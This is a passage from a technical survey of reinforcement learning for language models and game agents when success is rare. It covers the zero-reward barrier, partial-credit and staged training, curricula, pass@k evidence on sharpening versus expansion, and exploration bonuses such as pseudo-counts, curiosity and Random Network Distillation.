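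The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this game and this way of training. In 910 runs, including twelve changes to the training method, the count of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the count of winning attempts or of distinct games. But the threshold rose two to three times with lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser, and about one and a half times when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, as in standard GRPO. When the researchers fitted their formula without the runs at lower learning rates or other model sizes, it failed to predict those runs. At a success rate of 0.5%, an agent needs about 7,000 episodes to produce 35 successful groups of eight. It is unknown whether an agent that repairs software needs 35 successful groups, or ten times more or fewer.

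### When no attempt succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which the starting model never succeeded. The model reads a list of connections describing a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes leaving a centre, and has to write out the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Its success rate stayed at zero, as expected, because every advantage is zero when all the attempts in every group fail.

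Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods that looked better suited to the problem, and all three failed too. They call this the zero-reward barrier.

VinePPO tries to give credit to individual reasoning steps. It has the model finish the answer three times from the point before each step and three times from the point after, then credits the step with the difference in average reward. Because these rewards depend only on the final outcome, a step gets zero credit if all six continuations fail.

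Progress rewards use a different model, called the prover, to finish the answers. A prover that always fails gives no credit either, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained two stronger ones, which solved about 65% and 85% of the graphs. Between 50% and 60% of the step-level advantages were then nonzero. The model being trained still never solved a graph, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from this model. A prover may benefit from a half-finished search that the model could not continue.

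Best-of-N training rewards a model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage varied answers. But when failure is almost certain, the method gives very large weights to the failed answers. With no successes to reinforce, the updates only made the answers the model had just written less likely, and it ended up repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

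Poor implementations are unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs. All four methods learned to solve small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than plain GRPO. The two methods that assign credit to individual steps also trained for about five times as long as the others on the hard graphs. Better credit assignment sped up learning only when the model already succeeded some of the time.

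A starting model can also do worse than chance. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a larger model, on star graphs with 25 branches. The model made 16 attempts at each of 50 graphs and solved none. Choosing the first branch at random and then following it correctly would have solved 4% of the attempts, or about 32 of 800. The paper attributes the failure to a misleading bias from earlier training, which concentrated the model's choices on a wrong branch.

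### Partial credit

Progress rewards and VinePPO estimate the value of a step from final successes. Partial credit instead scores what the attempt achieved, so two failed attempts can receive different rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared partial credit with pass/fail reward while controlling the starting success rate.

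In their simplest task, a model had to produce a particular film quotation. They fine-tuned some models on the quotation to make it more likely, trained others to avoid it, and left the rest unchanged. Under pass/fail reward, a model scored only if it produced the complete quotation, with a small deduction for extra text. Partial credit depended on the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the quotation.

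| Model | Starting rate | After pass/fail reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quotation inserted | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation suppressed | 0.00% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit helped most when models started with a few successes per thousand attempts. At higher starting rates, pass/fail reward was enough, although Qwen2-7B did not improve for about the first 40 steps. Neither reward worked when 10,000 samples contained no success. The larger of the two Qwen3 models did worse than the smaller one because it never produced the quotation, so its size did not make up for a starting success rate of zero.

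The same pattern appeared on a competition mathematics problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate began at 3.9% and rose to 10.2% with pass/fail reward and to 92.2% with partial credit. For partial credit, a larger model judged each attempt against five milestones worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct answer earned 1. The later milestones were worth more so that the model would not learn to reach only the easy early ones.

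The version of this model trained to avoid the answer shows how partial credit can stop providing a learning signal. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer, 117. The five milestones add up to 0.6, and answering 118, the result of counting one pair twice, also received 0.6. Once every attempt in a group receives 0.6, every advantage is zero again, as in an all-fail group.

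Clay and colleagues found that partial credit greatly helped models that started with success rates between 0.3% and 4%, but never produced a correct answer when the measured starting rate was zero. They tested it on one quotation and one mathematics problem, with milestones written for that problem. Their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour the starting model has almost no chance of producing is broader than these results support.

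An earlier experiment varied the starting model by changing its pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry their skills over to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even its longest problems, with 20 operations. The models needed to have seen simple problems in the second setting during pretraining, but not long solutions.

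### Staged training

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, took a model from no observed success to solving nearly every task of one kind. They used programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In the main experiment, the factory must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours and reject it otherwise. Qwen3-4B-Instruct initially solved none of these tasks, even with 128 attempts at each (0% pass@128).

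Training with pass/fail reward from the start achieved nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed produced progress at first, but this levelled off after about 100 steps, and almost none of the programs passed every test. Programs can easily earn this partial credit without solving the task. For example, a factory that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct.

The successful recipe combined the two rewards:

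1. In a warm-up of about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests passed. Programs improved enough for a full solution to become possible, though fewer than 1% passed every test.
2. The reward then changed to pass/fail. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and the training curve looked flat.
3. The success rate then rose abruptly as the model found a strategy that worked across the whole family of tasks. Further training made this strategy reliable, and the model ended near 100%.

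Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period with little visible progress. Each training step used 48 tasks with 16 attempts each, so the flat stage contained about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes. A success rate can therefore look like zero on a chart and still provide enough successes to learn from, and stopping this run after 300 flat steps would have led to the wrong conclusion.

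The switch back to pass/fail reward mattered as much as the warm-up. When every attempt failed, partial credit still gave the model something to learn from by scoring some failures higher than others. Later, it kept rewarding programs that passed many tests for the wrong reason, while pass/fail reward went only to programs that solved the task. A short warm-up also made training faster and steadier on a related family of puzzles where the starting model occasionally succeeded.

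The abrupt rise also occurred with another model, Nemotron-14B, and in a different programming task about bouncing balls. But the warm-up did not work on harder puzzles, where the factory must add colours to the front of a tape. There, the share of tests passed rose slightly, then levelled off, and no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues also tried storing and reusing successful answers, which made the rise happen earlier but slowed the learning that followed.

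### Which easier tasks help

Prakash and Buvanesh got past the zero-reward barrier by making half of the training tasks smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. They did not change the reward or the algorithm. After learning the smaller graphs, the model began to solve the large ones as well.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the tasks and none of the hard half. Without separate results for the two halves, that average could be mistaken for progress on both.

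The useful graphs required the same kind of solution as the hard ones, on a smaller scale. The model had to follow a branch to its end, notice that it was wrong, go back and try another. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs already solved about 65% of the hard ten-by-ten graphs, so most of the skill carried over.

Because it is hard to know in advance which easy tasks will help a model learn the hard ones, Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three kinds of easy graph with the hard ones in equal parts, and the model learned to solve all four. They recommend including every easier version available. However, they tested this on one type of puzzle and one model, and the useless tasks would waste more time in a setting where each episode takes an hour. In a post about the work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful answers also helped. They had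 excluded such fine-tuning from the main experiment to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues also found that the kind of task mattered. They trained a model on basic factories, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on the target tasks. The model mastered the target tasks, which involve recognising sequences, after training on a family that involved recognising repeated patterns of colours. Its success rate on the target tasks stayed low after training on the other family, which involved reading the colours as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold.

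The gaps between difficulty levels also affect learning. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers, rewarding only exact answers. Accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps when they trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps with five-digit numbers alone. When they mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned one length after another, even though the tasks came in random order. When the mixture contained only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the nine-digit tasks stayed at zero.

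They explain this with a simplified model that already knows how to perform each step and has to learn to chain the steps together. The learning signal from tasks with L steps is proportional to

Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly how much more probability the model gives to the right next step than to an unrelated wrong one. When Δ is small, Δᴸ makes the signal from long tasks vanish. When Δ is close to 1, the task is nearly mastered and 1 − Δ makes the signal vanish again. Learning moves smoothly to longer tasks if they start to provide a signal before the shorter ones stop. If the gap is too wide, the model has almost finished learning the shorter tasks while the longer ones still look impossible, and progress stalls.

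Other small experiments fit this account. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent trained only on the hardest of six levels never succeeded there. Agents that started at any of the first four levels and worked up to the hardest all reached 100% success on it, while an agent that started at the fifth stayed at zero. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) finds that, in a simple task where an agent must learn to hit a small target, sparse reward can make learning exponentially slow without a curriculum.

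### No observed success and no chance of success

Reinforcement learning that started with zero success failed to improve in Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs and with Clay and colleagues' quotation, but it did improve in Manufactoria. These results seem to conflict partly because "zero" in each case means no success in a limited number of attempts. If all of n independent attempts fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 2.3% for one task with 128 failures and 0.03% for Clay and colleagues' 10,000 samples.

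A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so success is rarely impossible, but it may be too infrequent to appear within the training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that no run learned to use the hammer with the usual budget, while most runs did with four to eight times as much. For a switch ten times rarer, their formula gives even odds of learning it only at about 40 times the usual budget. Theorems about coverage describe the same limit for much longer answers, where no practical budget would be enough.

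The other part of the explanation is whether the reward distinguishes between failures and favours those closer to a solution. VinePPO gave every failed graph the same score. Edit distance can score one wrong answer above another just because its length is more suitable, even if its content is no closer to the quotation. The tests in Manufactoria distinguished between failed programs in a way that led towards working ones, at least for one family of puzzles. Easier tasks avoid the problem by supplying real successes, provided they teach a skill the hard task needs.

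A low starting success rate doesn't determine the outcome by itself either. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* reports that a video model's success rate on FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots, was 2.4% at the start and 2.5% after 1,000 steps of training with pass/fail reward. Qwen2-7B started at a similar 3.5% on the film quotation and reached 99.9%. Every success on the quotation reinforces the same words, whereas the successes on FlowFree are spread over different puzzles, or perhaps come from a few easy ones, and reinforcing one solution may do little to help the model solve the next puzzle.

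### From small worlds to long tasks

Experiments in small worlds may make take-off look more sudden than it would be in practice. All the obstacles in the key-and-hammer game share one rule, and so do all the Manufactoria tasks in the main experiment, so a model that finds the rule can solve everything at once. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest this is why their runs were all or nothing, though they have not looked inside the models to check. Fixes for software bugs have some steps in common, but no single rule fixes every bug. An agent might take off on one kind of bug and stay at zero success on another, so its average success rate would rise slowly and unevenly.

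Most of these tasks also require a single written answer. The star graphs, multiplication problems and factories have no environment that responds after each action, and an attempt takes seconds or minutes. Such short attempts made it practical to continue through the flat stage of 346,000 attempts in Manufactoria. Few developers could wait through that many attempts on software tasks that take many minutes each, so they could not easily tell whether a run was about to improve or never would.

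Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried their game on OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. On single decisions, it behaved much like the small models, switching tools less readily where its prior habit was stronger. But it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave commands the game did not accept, so they could not train it or test their count.

There is less evidence from agents that act over many steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. On tasks that involve two objects, the starting model scored 0.0%, and plain GRPO reached 53.5% at its best. The test set has only 128 tasks of six types, so a model that scores zero on one type could still succeed at it occasionally. Practice on the other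 five types, where the starting model succeeded between 3% and 10% of the time, may also have helped, as easier tasks did with the graphs.

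## Before-and-after tests of whether training reaches new tasks

Suppose a model solves none of a set of tasks before training and half of them afterwards. Training may have taught it solutions it could not produce before, which researchers call discovery or capability expansion. Or it may have made the model more likely to produce solutions it previously found once in a thousand attempts, which they call sharpening. If training with reward can only sharpen, a developer whose agent rarely succeeds would do better to improve the starting model than to train longer. Researchers test which has happened by comparing pass@k curves from before and after training as k grows.

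### What a crossing curve means

Suppose a starting model solves each of ten tasks 10% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 80% of the time and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per task (k) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 64% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The curves from before and after training cross at 16 attempts, so testing only up to eight attempts would show a gain, while testing only at 64 would show a loss. The crossing means that training raised the average success rate but made some tasks much harder for the model to solve. If training had only made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, the curves would meet at a large number of attempts without crossing. If the model had learned to solve new tasks without losing any old ones, it would still be ahead of the untrained model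 at that point.

### The case for sharpening

The debate began to grow rapidly in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with pass/fail rewards. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

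They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

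The last column amounts to a net loss of about 43 problems. Even on the problems it trained on, the model became more reliable but solved fewer of them at least once.

Training also added no new problems to those a model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The starting model solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. Lucky guesses explain little of the starting model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

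This is good evidence that the training methods of the time narrowed what a model could solve in a few hundred attempts, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps with groups of eight. Groups of 32 gave a slightly higher pass@128, though still below the starting model's. They suggested that better exploration, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns, might do more.

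### Longer training and a statistical check

Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 that researchers had stopped training too early. Using ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they argued that prolonged training across diverse subjects extends what a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested the released model on 1,060 competition problems with 128 attempts at each. It beat its starting model by 11.4 points at k = 1 but trailed by 2.1 points at k = 128. It never solved 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once, and it solved about 11 that the starting model never had. Longer training therefore did not prevent a net loss on mathematics for this model. On programming problems, Yang found no statistically supported loss with a normal limit on answer length.

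Yang's results also weaken the sceptical case. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang tested nine public models for both an early gain and a later loss, at the usual length limits. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after correction for the number of tests. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, whose curves all appeared to cross.

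The limit on answer length can change the result. On a mixed set of 1,000 problems, one starting model hit an 8,000-token limit in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit. At 16,000 tokens they crossed by an amount that could be chance, and at 32,000 the crossing was statistically supported. On the 1,060 competition problems with the longest limit, the curves for ProRL and DeepScaleR both crossed those of their starting models, but two larger seven-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

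When the loss was real, it came from a small minority of problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Most hard problems became easier, but on about 3% the model settled on a wrong answer. Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, and it still failed 83% of the time.

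In further runs from a single starting model, Yang sampled up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hardest of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did, though gaps that small could be due to chance. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and had solved 24 more problems by the end.

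Other results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a small model's pass@256 on school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, while its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They still call this sharpening, because the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal ability to detect reasoning mistakes hardly changed. The 2.4-point rise in pass@256 could also be called an expansion.

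### A search agent that improved at every k

*KARL* (Databricks, March 2026) studied the same question in agents that search document collections over many steps. It measured max@k, the best score among k attempts at a question, averaged over all questions. On a benchmark of 65 biomedical questions, three rounds of training raised max@k at every k up to 16. The trained agent's max@2 was higher than the starting model's max@16.

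The report concludes that the agent solves problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in 16. This does not follow, because the benchmark gives partial credit for each expected fact, so a higher average may mean fuller answers to the same questions. The two models' curves could also cross after 16 attempts, as ProRL's did at 25.

*KARL* also tracked individual questions from a different benchmark, on which each answer is right or wrong. Of the questions that the starting model failed 16 times, all of which were left out of training, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least some of the time. Some of this improvement would appear without any training. A model with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. A fair test would therefore compare the trained agent with a second set of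 attempts by the starting model.

### Varying the number of steps

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests the sceptical case on agents most directly. It measures PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k episodes succeeds when each may use the environment at most T times. Here, each use is one search.

The main test used 100 two-hop questions. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to search for the film and then for the director named in the result. Repeated attempts with one search each cannot replace the second search unless the model already knows part of the answer. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and each search returned one paragraph.

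Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, half two-hop and half comparisons between two things. They trained one with GRPO, in groups of eight, rewarding only exactly correct answers. They fine-tuned the other on one example episode per question, built from annotations of the relevant paragraphs. Each model made 64 attempts at every test question. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each model solved at least once. Two kinds of question allowed searching, with a limit of five searches.

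| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |

On two-hop questions, the agent trained with reward did slightly worse on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but pulled ahead at about four attempts. Usually the reward-trained agent leads on a single attempt and falls behind as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues interpret the result as expansion, since sharpening would have produced the largest gain on a single attempt.

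Varying the number of searches, T, showed that the trained agent's gain came from making better use of what it found, not from learning to search more deeply. With one search, the starting model solved 67 two-hop questions and the trained agent solved 71. With two searches, they solved 76 and 80, and further searches added little for either.

The fine-tuned model appears to have copied its examples too closely. In 64 attempts at a question, it produced about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the agent trained with reward. Imitation does not always narrow a model, since fine-tuning on worked solutions did the opposite in Yang's mathematics runs. Zhai and colleagues' examples all followed a fixed template.

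### How strong the evidence of expansion is

The rise from 77 to 81 consists of five questions gained and one lost, which is weak evidence of an effect. If training had no effect, each of these six changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (two-sided sign test). If the true rates were five gained and one lost per hundred, a study would need about 300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

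The comparison with the fine-tuned model gives stronger evidence. The agent trained with reward solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model did not, and the reverse happened once. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But this is one of several comparisons in the study, and it supports the narrower conclusion that reward worked better than imitating these particular examples. The fine-tuned model failed seven questions that the starting model had solved and solved three that it had not, a decline that could easily be chance.

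Other results in the study show how easily these counts change. A version of the agent saved 150 training steps before the end solved 78 two-hop questions. The fine-tuned model gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although its training included no mathematics. Zhai and colleagues simulated repeats of their experiment and got ranges of two to eight questions gained and one to five lost. They assumed that a model's true success rate equals its observed rate, so a question with no success in 64 attempts stays unsolved in every simulated repeat. The simulations therefore cannot test whether the starting model might have solved such a question with more luck.

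Failing a question 64 times also does not show that a model cannot solve it, because 64 failures are consistent with any success rate up to about 4.6% at the usual 95% level. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a question that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts, so their experiment could not establish expansion.

### Why agents might differ from single-answer mathematics

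Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported a stronger result for agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters in four environments, and the trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as attempts increased to 128. The result also held for PPO and for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares steps taken from the same situation.

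Training can make a long task look newly solvable by making each step more reliable, even if the model learns no new kind of action. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 0.9 to 0.95. The success rate rises from about one in 37,600 to one in 169. In 128 attempts, the starting model has a 0.3% chance of at least one success, and the trained model has a 53% chance. A mathematics solution also has many steps, but an agent receives new information after each action and has more opportunities to notice and repair a mistake.

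Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account, except that the trained agent did not choose better actions everywhere. It chose the better action in only 47% of cases in a programming environment and 43% in a grid-navigation game when placed in the same situations as the starting model. After the researchers introduced an error, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. Continuing from these errors, the trained agent completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Much of the gain therefore came from recovering after mistakes.

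Recovery takes turns, so the gain depended on how many the agent had. These are the pass@8 scores for the smaller model trained with GRPO:

| Environment | Quarter of the turns: starting model | Quarter of the turns: trained | All turns: starting model | All turns: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming with test results | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
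| Tool calls | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

A study that tested agents with few turns would have found no benefit from training. Most of the trained agent's disadvantage under that limit came from always training with the full number of turns. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training, the agent beat the starting model in all four environments with a quarter of the turns and kept its gains with the full number.

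They also compared the probabilities that the starting and trained models assigned to whole episodes in a command-line environment. The trained agent's single actions were fairly typical of the starting model, but its complete successful episodes were far less probable under the starting model than under the trained one. This supports the idea that training combines steps the model could already produce into longer sequences. The comparison does not measure the starting model's chance of success, because many differently worded episodes can solve the same task.

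Sharpening and discovery can therefore happen together. In the five two-hop questions that only Zhai and colleagues' trained agent solved, the starting model had found the right first paragraph but then repeated its search, chose the wrong name or wrote too narrow a query. The trained agent copied the right name directly into the next search. Training on other questions had strengthened this habit, which Zhai and colleagues describe as giving more probability to strategies the model already had.

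### What pass@k can settle

Comparing pass@k before and after training can show how many attempts training saves and whether the trained model has lost tasks that its starting model could solve. Both models need to be tested on the same tasks, with generous limits on length and turns. Adding tasks usually helps more than adding attempts per task. Yang calculates that, for one pair of models, 128 attempts at each of 4,000 problems would detect a real loss 88% of the time, compared with only 49% for the same number of attempts spread over 1,000 problems.

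A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a new ability from a large increase in a tiny success rate. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100,000 will both most likely score zero in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first model and 4% for the second, but a model that succeeds once in ten million attempts would almost certainly still score zero.

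The size of the starting success rate matters more for training than whether it is exactly zero, because it helps determine how many groups contain a success. The Manufactoria puzzles showed that reward can still work when pass@128 is zero. A developer who sees no successes in a test can put an upper limit on the starting rate, but cannot tell from that test alone whether training will find a first success.

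## Game experiments on exploration with delayed reward

Researchers first tested exploration methods extensively in video games. The best-known methods date from 2016 to 2020, and newer agents have beaten many of their scores. These early experiments are still useful tests of what an agent can do before it finds its first reward. More recent experiments in larger game worlds raise the question of whether an agent needs exploration methods when running the game takes little compute.

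### Why random play fails in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game for the Atari 2600 console, sends the player through a temple full of traps. The first points come from picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull. The player loses a life after a fall or a collision. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between rewards.

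If the route to the key takes 20 decisions and random play gets each one right one time in five, an agent playing at random would reach the key about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. The game resembles a combination lock because most mistakes end the attempt, and all attempts that fail to reach the key score the same. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that most agents published by then averaged close to zero points and never saw most of the 24 rooms on the first level.

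### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent extra reward for reaching states it had seldom visited. This novelty bonus has the same form as the one in UCB-VI, the algorithm with provable guarantees:

reward = game reward + β / √N(x)

N(x) is the number of times the agent has visited state x, and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit to a state earns β and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. Two attempts that both score zero in the game can now receive different rewards, so the agent has something to learn from. Because of the square root, the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty in an average of N observations. A bonus proportional to 1/N shrinks too fast, and Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that no such bonus can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

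Counting visits fails in a video game because the exact same screen hardly ever appears twice. They therefore trained a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is given the screens the agent has seen so far. If ρ is the model's probability for a screen and ρ′ is its probability after seeing that screen once more, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10, as if the agent had seen the screen ten times. A large relative increase means the screen was new. The bonus was 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

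The agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, which is about ten days of play at 60 frames a second. By 100 million frames, one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. The bonus also helped greatly in Venture, another of the five hard games tested.

Pseudo-counts work only if the density model's measure of similarity suits the game. A room should not count as new because a skull has moved slightly, but it should if the player now has a key. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), uses neural networks as density models. It points out that the theory requires the density model to learn more slowly over time, which is awkward for a network that has to adapt to new rooms.

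### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another way to detect novelty is to have the agent predict what will happen next and reward it when the prediction is wrong. Familiar situations become predictable and stop producing reward. Predicting every pixel is hard and mostly unnecessary, so Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had the agent predict a compressed description of the screen. They trained the network that produces this description to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it, so the description keeps what the agent can affect and drops things like drifting clouds. In the shooting game VizDoom, the curiosity reward greatly reduced the amount of play the agent needed to reach a distant goal. In Super Mario Bros., they trained the agent with curiosity as its only reward.

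Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then trained agents on curiosity alone, without any game reward, in 54 environments, including the Atari games. Many of the agents did well on the games' own scores. This may be due as much to how games are designed as to curiosity. Designers put new scenery beyond each obstacle, and a player who dies goes back to a familiar start, so games reward curiosity more reliably than most workplaces do.

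Curiosity fails when the environment contains something that stays unpredictable however often the agent looks at it. The standard example is a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next picture, so if it is rewarded for prediction errors, it can earn more by watching television than by exploring. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, soon after the first proposals to use prediction error as a reward. The problem remains even if the agent learns to describe only what it can affect, because an agent with a remote control can change the picture in unpredictable ways.

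An early remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, regardless of how large the error was. Static never becomes easier to predict, so the agent earns nothing for watching it. However, measuring this progress usually takes a lot of computation, which made the method difficult to use in hard games that required huge amounts of play.

### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues avoided the noisy television by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method, Random Network Distillation or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network, f, has random parameters that never change, and turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The predictor network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

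bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor learns to reproduce it well only on screens like those it has trained on, so a large error signals an unfamiliar screen. Each screen has one correct output, so the agent gains nothing from unpredictable events, such as a coin toss, once it has seen every possible result.

Ordinary training counts no reward after a game ends, which makes a curious agent too cautious, since an agent that dies attempting a difficult jump could still discover something in the next game. Random network distillation (RND) therefore uses two value functions. One predicts the score up to the end of the current game, and the other predicts novelty bonuses across games. The score prediction excludes later games because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

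Without the game's reward, agents using RND consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. With the reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Standard runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play, collected from 128 copies of the game running in parallel. Bellemare and colleagues reported 15 rooms, but the RND runs used nearly 40 times as much play, so the difference in results does not reflect the quality of the bonus alone.

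### Go-Explore

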